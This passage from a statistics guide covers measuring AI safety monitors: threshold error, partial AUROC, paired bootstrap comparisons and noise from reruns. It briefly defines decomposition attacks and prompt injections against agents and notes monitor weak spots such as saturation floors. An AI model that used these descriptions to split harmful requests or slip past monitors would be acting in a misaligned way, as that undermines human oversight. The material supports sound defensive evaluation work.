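T(1 − T)/n_h + s² × F(1 − F)/n_b

The T(1 − T)/n_h term is the ordinary variance of a proportion, and it is the only term left when the threshold is fixed. The other term comes from error in setting the threshold, which shifts the actual false positive rate by about √(F(1 − F)/n_b). Multiplying that shift by the slope of the ROC curve gives the resulting change in the true positive rate. ROC curves are usually steepest at low false positive rates, so small errors matter most there.

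The table shows standard errors for a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95, normal scores with equal spread, and 500 items in each class.

| False positive rate | True positive rate | Standard error, threshold fixed | Standard error, threshold reselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.022 | 0.070 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the ROC curve has a slope of 15, and estimating the threshold accounts for 90% of the variance in the true positive rate. Adding harmful items would therefore hardly narrow the interval. If the developers chose the threshold on the test's benign items, kept it fixed in the bootstrap and reported the result as the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, their nominal 95% interval would contain the true value in only about 47% of experiments.

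### Thresholds from separate data

Choosing the threshold on separate benign items imitates deployment, where developers set it on the data they have and then apply it to new transcripts. The results can vary a lot when the separate set is small.

Pramod and colleagues test monitors on two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful request into parts that look innocent. In a prompt injection, the agent reads a malicious instruction in a tool's output and follows it. The monitors score a conversation as it proceeds and flag it as soon as one score reaches the threshold. For decomposition attacks, the researchers reserve 58 of their 583 benign transcripts for calibration and use the other 525 for evaluation.

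Their main results use the threshold that works best on the 525 evaluation transcripts while keeping the false positive rate within 10%. As a check, they also set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the 58 calibration scores. With so few transcripts, the true false positive rate of such a threshold has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Six monitors built on Google's Gemma 4 26B had false positive rates of 8% to 13% on the evaluation transcripts. One monitor built on Qwen3.6 27B got a much stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 1.3%. It caught 54% of the attacks, compared with 86% when using the threshold chosen on the evaluation transcripts.

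The check's result for this monitor was bad luck, and it doesn't show that choosing the threshold on the evaluation set generally inflates the true positive rate. Over 500 random splits into calibration and evaluation transcripts, the average difference was zero for Gemma and 0.002 for Qwen. The threshold depended only on benign scores in both cases, so it couldn't be fitted to chance patterns in the harmful transcripts.

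The comparison differed for a timing metric, the share of harmful transcripts in which the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. Raising the threshold can improve this metric by removing premature flags, so Pramod and colleagues picked the threshold that maximised it on the harmful transcripts, within the limit on false alarms. For decomposition attacks, the metric averaged about 0.12 higher than with calibration thresholds. Pramod and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the different rules for choosing a threshold rather than to overfitting. Developers who set their threshold from benign scores alone can still expect the lower figure.

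Using the same data to select cases and to estimate their scores can bias the estimates. Bürger and colleagues found this when they designed a score for written reasoning. The score divides the rate at which the reasoning acknowledges an attribute, such as a patient's sex, by a minimum estimate of how often that attribute influenced the answer. The ratio is unstable when the influence is close to zero, so they calculate it only if adding the attribute raises the rate of the answer in question by more than 8 percentage points. Cases whose influence looks too large by chance pass this filter more often, and if the same samples were used to calculate their scores, the scores would be too low because the influence is in the denominator. Bürger and colleagues avoid this by using 1,000 samples of reasoning per condition to apply the filter and another 1,000 to calculate the score.

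### Partial AUROC and log-AUROC

A metric that averages over a range of false positive rates depends less on any single benign item. Storf and colleagues use a partial AUROC that covers rates from 0 to 0.20. To calculate it, the tester can take the 20% of benign items with the highest scores, find the share of harmful items that outrank each one, counting ties as one half, and average these shares. With 500 benign items, 100 contribute to the result, whereas only five set a 1% threshold. A random monitor gets 0.1 because its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, which averages 0.1 over this range.

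Each bootstrap resample needs its own top 20%. With scores from 1 to 10, the 20% boundary often falls within a group of tied benign items, and the software should then count only the fraction of the group that fits inside the boundary. This corresponds to joining neighbouring points of the ROC curve with straight lines.

The log-AUROC is the area under the ROC curve when the false positive rate is on a logarithmic axis. Testers usually run the axis from a small positive number, ε, to 1 and divide the area by the axis's length. The axis can't start at zero because the logarithm of zero is undefined. With ε at 0.001, false positive rates from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 10%, and from 10% to 100% each get a third of the weight. This weighting matches the idea that cutting false alarms tenfold is equally valuable anywhere on the scale, but it gives the few highest benign scores a large influence on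 the result.

For example, a test might have 100 benign items, one of which is an outlier that scores above half of the harmful items. The other 99 score below 90% of the harmful items and above the remaining 10%. The table shows how the results would differ if the sample had by chance contained another ordinary benign item instead of the outlier.

| Metric | With the outlier | Without it | Change |
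|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.004 |
| Partial AUROC, 0 to 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Log-AUROC, ε = 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Log-AUROC, ε = 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The log-AUROC also depends on ε, even though the test contains no information about false positive rates between 0 and 1%. Lowering ε only gives more weight to the same outlier.

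When Storf and colleagues ran six monitors three times each on one of their sets of synthetic transcripts, the log-AUROC varied widely between runs for many of the monitors and was very sensitive to ε. They chose the partial AUROC instead, and in a similar experiment its standard error from rerunning was small compared with the differences between monitors. The two experiments used different transcripts and partly different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the metric, and they cover only run-to-run noise. More generally, the partial AUROC should be steadier because replacing one benign item changes it much less, as the table shows.

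On the main test set of thousands of transcripts, one of Storf and colleagues' monitors had a partial AUROC of 0.81, with a bootstrap interval of 0.79 to 0.83. The interval is narrow partly because the partial AUROC covers false positive rates from 0 to 0.20, which includes thresholds that few developers would use. If reviewers can handle a false positive rate of only 1%, then 95% of that range is beyond their capacity. Storf and colleagues sensibly used the partial AUROC to select among prompts, but a developer who will operate at 1% should also report the true positive rate there, even if its interval is wide.

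### When the bootstrap fails

As with the full AUROC, the bootstrap interval for each of these metrics has zero width when the test scores separate the classes perfectly. The bootstrap can't produce a benign score higher than the highest one in the test set, even if such scores occur in deployment.

This limitation also distorts less extreme results. Suppose the developers set the threshold just above the highest benign score, so that the test has no false alarms. About 63% of resamples include the highest-scoring benign item, regardless of how many items the test has, and the threshold then stays the same. In the other 37%, it falls, or stays the same if the next score is tied. The threshold never rises in a resample, but in a new test of the same size, the highest benign score would exceed the old one about half the time. The bootstrap therefore leaves out the cases in which the monitor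 would need a stricter threshold and catch fewer harmful transcripts. The problem is milder when the threshold allows five false alarms, and it mostly disappears when it allows several dozen.

Coarse scores can cause a more visible failure, in which no threshold meets the limit on the false positive rate. If 15% of benign transcripts get the highest possible score, even the strictest threshold has a false positive rate of 15%. Pramod and colleagues call this rate the monitor's saturation floor. Most of their monitors had a valid threshold at their limit of 10%, but at 2%, five of the six combinations of a main Gemma monitor and an attack type had none.

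A monitor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message a single whole-number score, which left almost no choice of threshold. Flagging scores of 9 or more produced a false positive rate of 13.7%, and flagging only 10s produced no false positives. Because the false positive rate was limited to 10%, the researchers had to use the stricter threshold, at which the monitor caught 55% of the decomposition attacks.

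A monitor whose false positive rate is just below the limit can have a valid threshold on the actual test data but none in some resamples. Pramod and colleagues ran 2,000 resamples, drawing benign and harmful transcripts separately and choosing a new threshold each time. When no threshold met the 10% false positive limit, they counted the detection rate as zero, as if the monitor had flagged nothing. Their simplest Gemma monitor, which sees only the agent's current message, caught 78% of decomposition attacks, but its interval extended down to zero because 12% of its resamples had no valid threshold.

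The 12% is about what resampling alone would produce. The monitor's reported false positive rate was 8.6%, or 45 of 525 benign transcripts. If all 45 had the maximum score, a resample would exceed the limit when it contained at least 53 such transcripts, which would happen about 12% of the time. The interval's lower end therefore reflects how close the monitor is to an arbitrary limit. It doesn't mean the monitor might catch nothing at its current threshold.

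Counting these resamples as zero is defensible if the developers would switch the monitor off when it exceeded the limit. Even then, a single interval hides that about 12% of the results are zero and the rest are near 0.78. Reporting both the share of invalid resamples and an interval for the valid ones would be clearer. Bürger and colleagues do something similar for individual cases, because their score is undefined where an attribute has too little influence. They average the score over a group of cases only if it is defined for more than five of them, and they print the number of such cases next to each result.

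Reviewing a random sample of the top-scoring transcripts avoids the sudden drop to zero. Suppose 11% of benign transcripts and 78% of attacks have the maximum score. If reviewers check a random ten elevenths of the transcripts with that score, the false positive rate is 10% and the monitor still catches about 71% of attacks. Repeating this calculation in every resample would put the lower end of the interval for the simplest Gemma monitor near 0.7. This method joins the points of the ROC curve with straight lines, as the partial AUROC does for ties, but the result is accurate only if the developers are willing to review a random sample of the tied transcripts.

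The bootstrap also treats related harmful transcripts as independent. Pramod and colleagues include each decomposition attack in two versions, one plain and one with benign requests mixed in, and draw the versions separately. Because both versions contain the same harmful requests, drawing whole attacks would be safer.

### Exact intervals and the rule of three

An exact binomial interval works even when the monitor raises no false alarms. If the true false positive rate is p, the probability of no flags on n independent benign items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. For example, if the monitor flags none of 3,000 benign items, the upper bound on its false positive rate is about 0.1%.

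The bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval uses a tail probability of 2.5% instead of 5%, so its upper end is about 3.7/n, or 0.12% for 3,000 items. Both figures assume independent items, so 3,000 transcripts from 300 similar tasks would support a weaker claim.

By this rule, a small test can establish little about a strict threshold. The Claude Haiku monitor had no false alarms on about 130 benign transcripts, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on its false positive rate. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.01%, developers would need about 30,000 benign transcripts with no false alarms.

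Unlabelled deployment traffic can supply enough transcripts to estimate a low false positive rate. If 10 transcripts in 100,000 are harmful, the share of all traffic that a monitor flags exceeds its false positive rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. If the monitor flags 100 of 100,000 independent transcripts, the exact interval for the flagged share is 0.08% to 0.12%. Developers can therefore set a threshold on real traffic and use their labelled harmful transcripts only to estimate the true positive rate. This approach requires them to be reasonably sure that harmful transcripts are rare, and it stops working when the false positive rate is close to the rate of harm itself.

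Exact methods can also give a range for the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. In about 96% of tests with 500 random benign items, between one and nine of the items score above the true 1% threshold. In those tests, the true threshold lies between the highest and the tenth-highest benign score, and the developers can calculate the true positive rate at each. For the monitor in the table of standard errors, this range would typically be about 0.3 to 0.6. A complete interval would be somewhat wider, because the harmful items are a sample too. The method requires no assumptions about the shape of the score distribution. The range is wide because 500 benign items are too few to estimate a 1% threshold precisely.

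### Smooth ROC curves

Developers can get narrower intervals by assuming that the ROC curve has a particular shape. The most common choice is the binormal model, in which some rescaling of the scores makes them normally distributed in both classes. The curve is then

true positive rate = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(false positive rate))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number a is the distance between the average harmful and benign scores, divided by the standard deviation of the harmful scores. The number b is the standard deviation of the benign scores divided by that of the harmful ones. The software estimates a and b from all the scores, so the 495 benign items below a 1% threshold also help to determine the curve there. Developers can bootstrap the model by refitting it to each resample.

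The fitted curve extends to any false positive rate, including rates far too low for the test to measure. This is convenient but risky, because curves that look alike where data are plentiful can differ at very low false positive rates. Both monitors in the table below have normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.95.

| False positive rate | True positive rate, equal spread | True positive rate, harmful scores spread 25% wider |
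|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.36 |

With 500 items per class, a tester could hardly tell the two monitors apart at a 10% false positive rate, but at 0.1% one catches more than 1.5 times as many harmful transcripts as the other. A model that assumes equal spread would give the second monitor a narrow interval in the wrong place. Estimating b avoids that mistake, but the result still depends on the normal shape holding in the tail.

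Scores on real benign work may not follow such a shape. Suppose 1 in 200 benign transcripts records authorised security testing, and the monitor gives these transcripts the maximum score because it can't distinguish them from sabotage. No threshold below the maximum can then bring the false positive rate under 0.5%. A test with 500 benign items would contain two or three of these transcripts on average, and none about 8% of the time. A smooth curve fitted mainly to the ordinary transcripts could predict useful performance at a 0.1% false positive rate, where the monitor has no valid threshold. Developers who rely on a smooth curve should plot it against the observed one and read the highest-scoring benign transcripts, since a few unusual tasks can determine how the monitor performs at a strict threshold.

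## Comparing two monitors on the same items

Developers often test monitors to choose between them, for example to decide whether a new prompt catches more sabotage than the old one. For this they need the difference between two scores. If both monitors scored the same items, the difference can be much more precise than either score, because an unusually hard set of items lowers both.

### The paired bootstrap

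To bootstrap a difference, the developers:

1. Draw one set of items with replacement, just as they would for a single monitor.
2. Calculate both monitors' metrics on that set and keep the difference.
3. Repeat both steps several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

Each bootstrap resample must use the same items for both monitors, so an item drawn three times for one is also drawn three times for the other. Drawing a separate set for each monitor would treat them as if they were tested on different items, which usually makes the interval too wide. If the monitors were run several times on each item, each draw of an item includes all of its runs from both monitors. If the 95% interval for the difference between the monitors excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

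Gulati and Wunder use this method to compare a judge with their probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On 1,319 answers by the model Gemma 3, the AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was 0.848 for the judge and 0.879 for the probe. The paired interval for the difference (probe minus judge) ran from 0.001 to 0.063. On answers by another model, Qwen2.5, the difference was −0.015, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.017, so it is unclear from that test which one ranks answers better.

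Two monitors' error rates should be compared at comparable operating points. One monitor might give a 7 as rarely as another gives a 9, so flagging everything from 7 upwards would favour whichever monitor gives higher scores. The developers can instead compare true positive rates at the same false positive rate, choosing both thresholds again on the benign items in each resample. Gulati and Wunder have both detectors flag the same number of answers. They had previously matched the detectors' precision on training data, which doesn't guarantee equal precision on test data.

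The probe had a slightly lower AUROC than the judge, but when each detector flagged 5% of the Qwen2.5 answers, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Developers should therefore decide which metric matters before they see the results.

### The covariance term

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. Let B₁ and B₂ be the two monitors' between-item variances, W₁ and W₂ their within-item variances, and C the covariance between their item means. With k runs of each monitor on the same N items,

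variance of the difference = (B₁ + B₂ − 2C + W₁/k + W₂/k) / N

C is large when the same items are hard for both monitors. The within-item variances have no corresponding term because, as Miller points out, the chance deviations of two models on the same question are uncorrelated. Pairing therefore reduces only dataset noise.

Suppose two monitors have true positive rates near 0.8 on the same 200 harmful items. Each has a between-item variance of 0.12 and a within-item variance of 0.04, like the monitor in the earlier worked example, and their item means have a correlation of 0.9. The covariance of the item means is 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108, so the between-item variance of the difference is 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.108 = 0.024. The within-item variances add up to 0.08.

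The last column of the table gives the observed difference needed for significance at the 5% level, which is 1.96 standard errors.

| Comparison | Calculation | Standard error | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, 1 run | √((0.24 + 0.08)/200) | 0.040 | 7.8 points |
| Unpaired, 5 runs | √((0.24 + 0.016)/200) | 0.036 | 7.0 points |
| Paired, 1 run | √((0.024 + 0.08)/200) | 0.023 | 4.5 points |
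| Paired, 5 runs | √((0.024 + 0.016)/200) | 0.014 | 2.8 points |
| Paired, unlimited runs | √(0.024/200) | 0.011 | 2.1 points |

With a single run per monitor, dataset noise makes up 75% of the variance of each monitor's score, but run-to-run noise makes up 77% of the variance of the paired difference. Averaging five runs reduces the standard error of one monitor's score by only about 10%, but reduces that of the paired difference by 38%. Reruns can therefore be worth doing when comparing two monitors, even if they add little precision to each monitor's own score.

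When both monitors have the same B and W, run-to-run noise exceeds dataset noise in a single-run comparison if the correlation between the monitors' item means is above 1 − W/B, which is two thirds here. The correlation could easily be above that for two versions of a prompt for the same model, but might not be for two models that tend to fail on different items. At a correlation of 0.5, the between-item variance of the difference would be 0.12, and dataset noise would still be larger than run-to-run noise.

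In the extreme case, a monitor is compared with itself, so the item means cancel exactly and only run-to-run noise remains. For this monitor, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of √(0.08/200), or 0.02. A developer who changed one irrelevant word in the prompt could easily see the true positive rate move by 3 points.

The developers can calculate the standard error of an existing comparison by subtracting one monitor's mean score from the other's on each item, then dividing the standard deviation of these differences by √N. For tasks with several transcripts each, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences instead of the scores. Pairing removes the part of a task's difficulty that affects both monitors equally, but one monitor may still be better at particular kinds of task, so differences within a task may still be correlated. *Resolution Diagnostics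 for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that, after accounting for grouping by subject, separating five or six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models would have required more than MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions.

To predict how much additional runs would help, developers need the correlation between item means, which is higher than the correlation between single-run scores. In the worked example, the item means have a correlation of 0.9, and the single-run scores have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. If the developers used 0.675 by mistake, they would put the between-item variance of the difference at 0.078 instead of 0.024 and greatly underestimate how much reruns would help.

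### The same effect on a coding benchmark

Wang gives a similar table for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Averaging here means averaging over many answers to each problem.

| Comparison | Standard error | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

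Averaging without pairing helps more on HumanEval than in the monitor example. It lowers the needed difference from 11 to 8 points, which corresponds to roughly half the variance, so about half of a model's variance must be run-to-run noise. Pairing alone also roughly halves the variance, by removing most of the dataset noise. Using the two together removes most of both kinds of noise and leaves a needed difference of 2 to 4 points.

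The choice of method affects published comparisons. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave separate HumanEval intervals of about ±7 points. By that unpaired method, two models would have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and Wang notes that many of the reported differences are smaller.

Wang also uses 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. With a paired bootstrap, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised it to 3.5.

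Averaging over enough runs can make even a trivial difference statistically significant. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 0.60 probability of being right on each question and the other with a 0.61 probability. Enough runs would establish this 1-point difference, but in a single run its standard error is 7 points. If each model's answers were instead decided by majority vote over many runs, both models would get every question right. Developers still have to decide how large a difference would change their choice of monitor.

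### DeLong's test for two AUROCs

For the AUROC, the formula that corresponds to the paired bootstrap is DeLong's test for correlated curves. It uses placements, which are each item's share of correctly ranked comparisons with the opposite class. The tester subtracts one monitor's placement from the other's on every item. The squared standard error of the AUROC difference is then

(variance of the harmful items' differences)/n_h + (variance of the benign items' differences)/n_b

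Subtracting item by item accounts for the covariance automatically. The difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

The two runs in the first section's table of ten transcripts can stand in for two monitors, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.90. Only D's placement changes among the harmful transcripts, from 0.8 to 1, and only F's changes among the benign ones, from 0.6 to 0.8. Each class therefore has one difference of 0.2 and four of zero, with a variance of 0.008. The standard error of the AUROC difference is √(0.008/5 + 0.008/5), or 0.057, so the difference of 0.04 is only 0.7 standard errors. Treating the two AUROCs as independent would give a standard error of 0.165, nearly three times as large.

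As with a single monitor, the tester first averages placements over the runs. The bootstrap is again simpler for grouped transcripts or a partial AUROC.

### Counting disagreements

When each monitor has run once and either flags an item or doesn't, only the items on which they disagree can show which is better. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for judges that check written reasoning, uses McNemar's test for this. The test compares the number of items that only the first judge got right with the number that only the second got right, leaving out items that both got right or both got wrong.

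Wang shows that this approach and the bootstrap nearly agree in large samples. If only the first monitor is right on a items and only the second is right on b items, the difference in accuracy is about (a − b)/√(a + b) standard errors from zero. In the worked example, the monitors should disagree on about 21 of the 200 items. If those items split 15 to 6, the difference is 9 items, or 4.5 percentage points. That is 9/√21, or about 1.96, standard errors from zero, which matches the table.

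An exact test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if each disagreement were a coin flip. For 15 to 6, it gives a p-value of 0.078, and the split would have to be 16 to 5 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The exact test is more conservative because only whole-number splits are possible, so it's a reasonable choice when there are only a few dozen disagreements.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applies bootstrap intervals and exact tests to 27 comparisons between language-model judges and a cheaper judging system called Jev. Each method found eight differences, and seven were the same. In one of the two cases where the methods disagreed, the exact test gave a p-value of 0.032 but the bootstrap interval included zero.

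The bootstrap is less reliable with few items, especially for right-or-wrong scores. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), coverage for binary scores averaged 63% with 15 items and 89% with 100. For ratings on a scale, coverage averaged 91% and 95% at the same sizes. If two monitors never disagree in a small test, the bootstrap interval for their difference has zero width.

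### Why overlapping intervals don't show equality

Two monitors' separate intervals can overlap even when a paired comparison detects a difference, so looking for overlap, as readers often do, can mislead. Suppose the two monitors in the worked example flag 77% and 83% of the harmful items in a single run. Their separate intervals, about 71% to 83% and 78% to 88%, overlap. But the difference of 6 points exceeds the 4.5 points needed in a paired comparison, and its interval is about 1.5 to 10.5 points.

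With these monitors, the separate intervals overlap whenever the scores differ by less than about 11 points. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is too strict a test even for monitors tested on different items, where a difference of 7.8 points is enough for significance, because two independent errors are rarely both large and in opposite directions. If intervals based on 1.96 standard errors don't overlap, the difference is significant, since the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard errors.

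In Gulati and Wunder's result for Gemma 3, the paired interval for the difference between the judge and the probe just excludes zero, although their separate intervals would overlap by more than half their length. If the scores have normal distributions with equal spread, those intervals would be about 0.80 to 0.89 for the judge and 0.84 to 0.92 for the probe. Gulati and Wunder warn against deriving a difference from two separate intervals.

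Storf and colleagues rely several times on whether confidence intervals overlap. They decided that 1,000 synthetic transcripts per set were enough because the intervals for different prompts mostly no longer overlapped, which is a stricter criterion than they needed. They also tried four ways of improving a monitor built on the open model Kimi K2.6. One was to choose the best of 15 prompts, and they concluded from overlapping intervals that none of the others did significantly better.

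That conclusion may well be right, since the best prompt and a fine-tuned version had almost identical intervals, about 0.90 to 0.92. A paired analysis could strengthen the case. If the two results have a correlation of 0.7 across repeated samples of transcripts, the interval for their difference would extend only about 0.008 to either side, which would rule out all but a very small improvement.

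A non-significant difference isn't evidence that two monitors are equal, because a small test may be too imprecise to detect a real difference. To show that the monitors are practically equal, developers have to choose a margin, such as 3 points, and show that the difference is neither above 3 nor below −3. Testing each side at the 5% level is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and 3. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* uses this pair of tests to define parity between judges.

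In the worked example, the 90% interval from a single paired run extends 3.8 points to either side of the observed difference, so it can't fit within a 3-point margin even if that difference is zero. With five runs, the interval extends 2.3 points to either side, so it fits within the margin if the observed difference is no larger than about 0.7 points.

### Choosing the best of 45 monitors

Storf and colleagues tested 15 prompts on each of three models, which gives 45 monitors. When developers pick the highest scorer from a group like this, its score is too high on average, because the top monitor usually ranks first partly because of chance.

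Suppose 45 monitors all have a true positive rate of 0.80 and the developers run each once on the same 200 items, with the same variances and correlation as in the worked example. The highest of 45 independent normal values is on average 2.2 standard deviations above their mean. Noise that affects all the monitors equally can't change which one scores highest, so only the remaining noise, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, inflates the top score on average. The top score would average about 0.835, which is 3.5 points too high. An ordinary 95% interval around it would contain 0.80 only about 70% of the time. With five runs per item, the inflation would fall to 2.2 points.

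Real differences between the monitors reduce the inflation. If their true rates had a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would be nearly 6 points better than the average candidate, and its score would be only 1.7 points too high. Choosing the top scorer would still be sensible, but its score would need correcting.

The simplest way to avoid inflating a score through selection is to choose the monitor on one set of items and report its score on a held-out set. Storf and colleagues chose their monitors on synthetic transcripts, then tested them on 7,500 transcripts from real sandboxes. The two chosen monitors, one from each synthetic set, had partial AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.866 on the test transcripts. Because those transcripts played no part in the choice, an ordinary confidence interval is valid. The difference between a monitor's synthetic and test scores doesn't measure the inflation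 from selection, because the two kinds of transcript also differ in difficulty.

The protection lasts only while the test set plays no part in later choices. Storf and colleagues also recommend a prompt refined by hand, partly because its 0.895 was the highest test score in their experiments. Selecting the highest of several test scores inflates the estimate, although probably by less than 0.01 with 7,500 transcripts. Gulati and Wunder avoid the problem by fixing one main configuration of their probe in advance. They also scored alternative settings on the test data, but say these results don't justify choosing a different configuration afterwards.

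Developers with a single test set can split it, using one part to choose a monitor and the other to estimate its performance. They should keep all transcripts of the same task in the same part. Otherwise, a monitor chosen because it happened to do well on a task would be tested on that task again, which would inflate the final estimate. Splitting 200 items in half makes both the choice and the estimate less precise, which is a serious drawback for a small test.

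**Correction for multiple comparisons.** If the judges in each of 27 pairs were equal, 27 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce about 1.35 false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction, which *C2-Faith* uses, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Comparing 44 new monitors with an existing one would then require p-values below 0.05/44. In the worked example with one run, this would raise the difference needed for significance from 4.5 to 7.4 points. Testing all 990 pairs of 45 monitors would raise it to 9.2 points.

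Holm's method gives the same protection but can find more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/27 (for 27 tests), the next smallest with 0.05/26, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three of the eight differences remained after this correction. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses Holm's method when comparing automatic evaluators of radiology reports. Several of the best evaluators had overlapping intervals, so the paper also compares each pair on the same cases with a randomization test. This test repeatedly swaps the two evaluators' results on randomly chosen cases to see how large a difference arises by chance.

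*A Judge Should Know What Changed* instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all differences reported as significant. This suits a search for promising monitors, where a few false leads are acceptable. Gulati and Wunder state that they make no correction for testing six combinations of model and dataset. With a Bonferroni correction for six tests, the Gemma 3 interval that began at 0.001 would include zero.

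A difference can also remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Storf and colleagues describe their four improved Kimi monitors as essentially tied within each environment, but in one environment with about 1,500 transcripts, the partial AUROC was 0.788 for the hand-refined prompt and 0.655 for one written by an automatic optimiser. Judging by the width of their main interval, and assuming independent transcripts, this gap would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 30 pairs across the five environments.

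These corrections address whether two monitors differ. They don't lower the winner's inflated score.

Developers who can't spare a held-out set can use the bootstrap to estimate how much selection inflates the winner's score. In each resample, they recalculate all 45 scores, choose a new winner, and subtract that winner's score on the full test set from its score in the resample. The average difference is their estimate of the inflation, which they subtract from the actual winner's score.

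An interval taken directly from the winning scores in the resamples would be too high. Resampling adds noise to scores that already contain noise, so the winning scores are on average even higher than the original one. With 45 equally good monitors, the winning score would average about 0.85 across resamples, further from the true 0.80 than the observed 0.835.

The subtraction helps but can be too small. With 45 equal monitors, it removes about 2.5 of the 3.5 points, because monitors that were lucky in the original data also tend to win in the resamples. If the monitors' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, it removes about 1.5 of the 1.7 points. A held-out set is therefore the safest choice when the leading candidates are close together.

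Repeating the selection also shows how stable the choice is. If one monitor wins 90% of the resamples, its lead depends little on which items the test happened to include. If five monitors each win about 20%, the developers could reasonably choose the cheapest. The bootstrap should also repeat any other step that uses the data. For example, when Gulati and Wunder measure how their probe varies with its training data, they reselect the parts of the model it reads for every training resample.

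## How large the two kinds of noise are in practice

Whether a monitor is worth rerunning depends on the between-item variance B and the within-item variance W. Few researchers have measured both, and their results seem to conflict. Storf and colleagues call run-to-run noise small compared with dataset noise for their monitors. Wang finds that run-to-run noise is usually larger than dataset noise in benchmark comparisons of language models.

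### Rerunning monitors

Storf and colleagues based their claim on an experiment with two sets of 1,000 synthetic transcripts. For each set, they built six monitors by pairing each of three models with a short and a long prompt, ran each monitor three times at temperature 1, and calculated a standard error from the three results. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on one set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 on the other. The standard error of the partial AUROC across reruns was small compared with the differences between monitors.

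The main text compares the noise from rerunning with dataset noise, not with the gaps between monitors. Those gaps can be so large that both kinds of noise look small next to them. The appendix plots the errors from rerunning but gives no figure for dataset noise, so it doesn't establish which kind is larger.

Their other results allow a rough estimate. One monitor's partial AUROC interval of 0.79 to 0.83 on the 7,500 test transcripts implies a standard error of about 0.010, which would grow by a factor of √7.5 to 0.028 for 1,000 similar transcripts. If the monitor scored each transcript once, the 0.028 includes both kinds of noise, which would be equal if each were 0.020. Dataset noise is therefore larger if the results of single runs on 1,000 transcripts have a standard deviation below about 0.02. That seems plausible for a good monitor, but the threshold is only approximate because the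 synthetic transcripts differ in difficulty from the test transcripts.

The spread of results across three runs is also a very imprecise measure of run-to-run noise. The researchers could estimate this noise better from their existing scores by separating B from W in the placements of each class, as described earlier. They could then report the two kinds of noise side by side.

The fine-tuning experiment by Storf and colleagues comes closer to a direct comparison. They trained monitors from the open model Kimi K2.6 with two recipes, running each recipe three times with different random seeds, and tested all the monitors on the same transcripts.

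| Training recipe | Partial AUROC | 95% bootstrap interval | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and score | 0.907 | 0.897 to 0.916 | 0.003 |
| Score only | 0.903 | 0.892 to 0.912 | 0.007 |

The range of three normal values is on average 1.7 standard deviations, so the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.002 for the first recipe and 0.004 for the second. The bootstrap standard error is about 0.005 for both. The variance between seeds is therefore about an eighth of the bootstrap variance for the first recipe and two thirds for the second. Run-to-run noise alone should be a smaller share, because retraining also changes the monitor itself. These estimates are compatible with Storf and colleagues' claim, but two ranges of three values each are too little data to confirm or reject it.

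A bootstrap over transcripts already includes run-to-run noise, so the confidence intervals don't depend on the claim. The claim does matter for deciding whether averaging several runs would have made the intervals noticeably narrower.

### Comparing models on capability benchmarks

Wang measured both kinds of noise in the score difference between two language models answering the same questions. The measurements cover more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, most of which test mathematics or programming. They exclude pairs whose scores are so far apart that the better model is obvious.

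On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the dataset part of the standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run part. Variance is the square of the standard error, so dataset noise made up less than a fifth of the total variance of the difference. For the two training runs on SWE-bench Verified discussed in the previous section, the dataset part was about a sixth of the run-to-run part, or less than 3% of the variance. At that ratio, averaging five answers should shrink the standard error by a factor of 2.1. This agrees with the rise from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors that Wang found when averaging five checkpoints.

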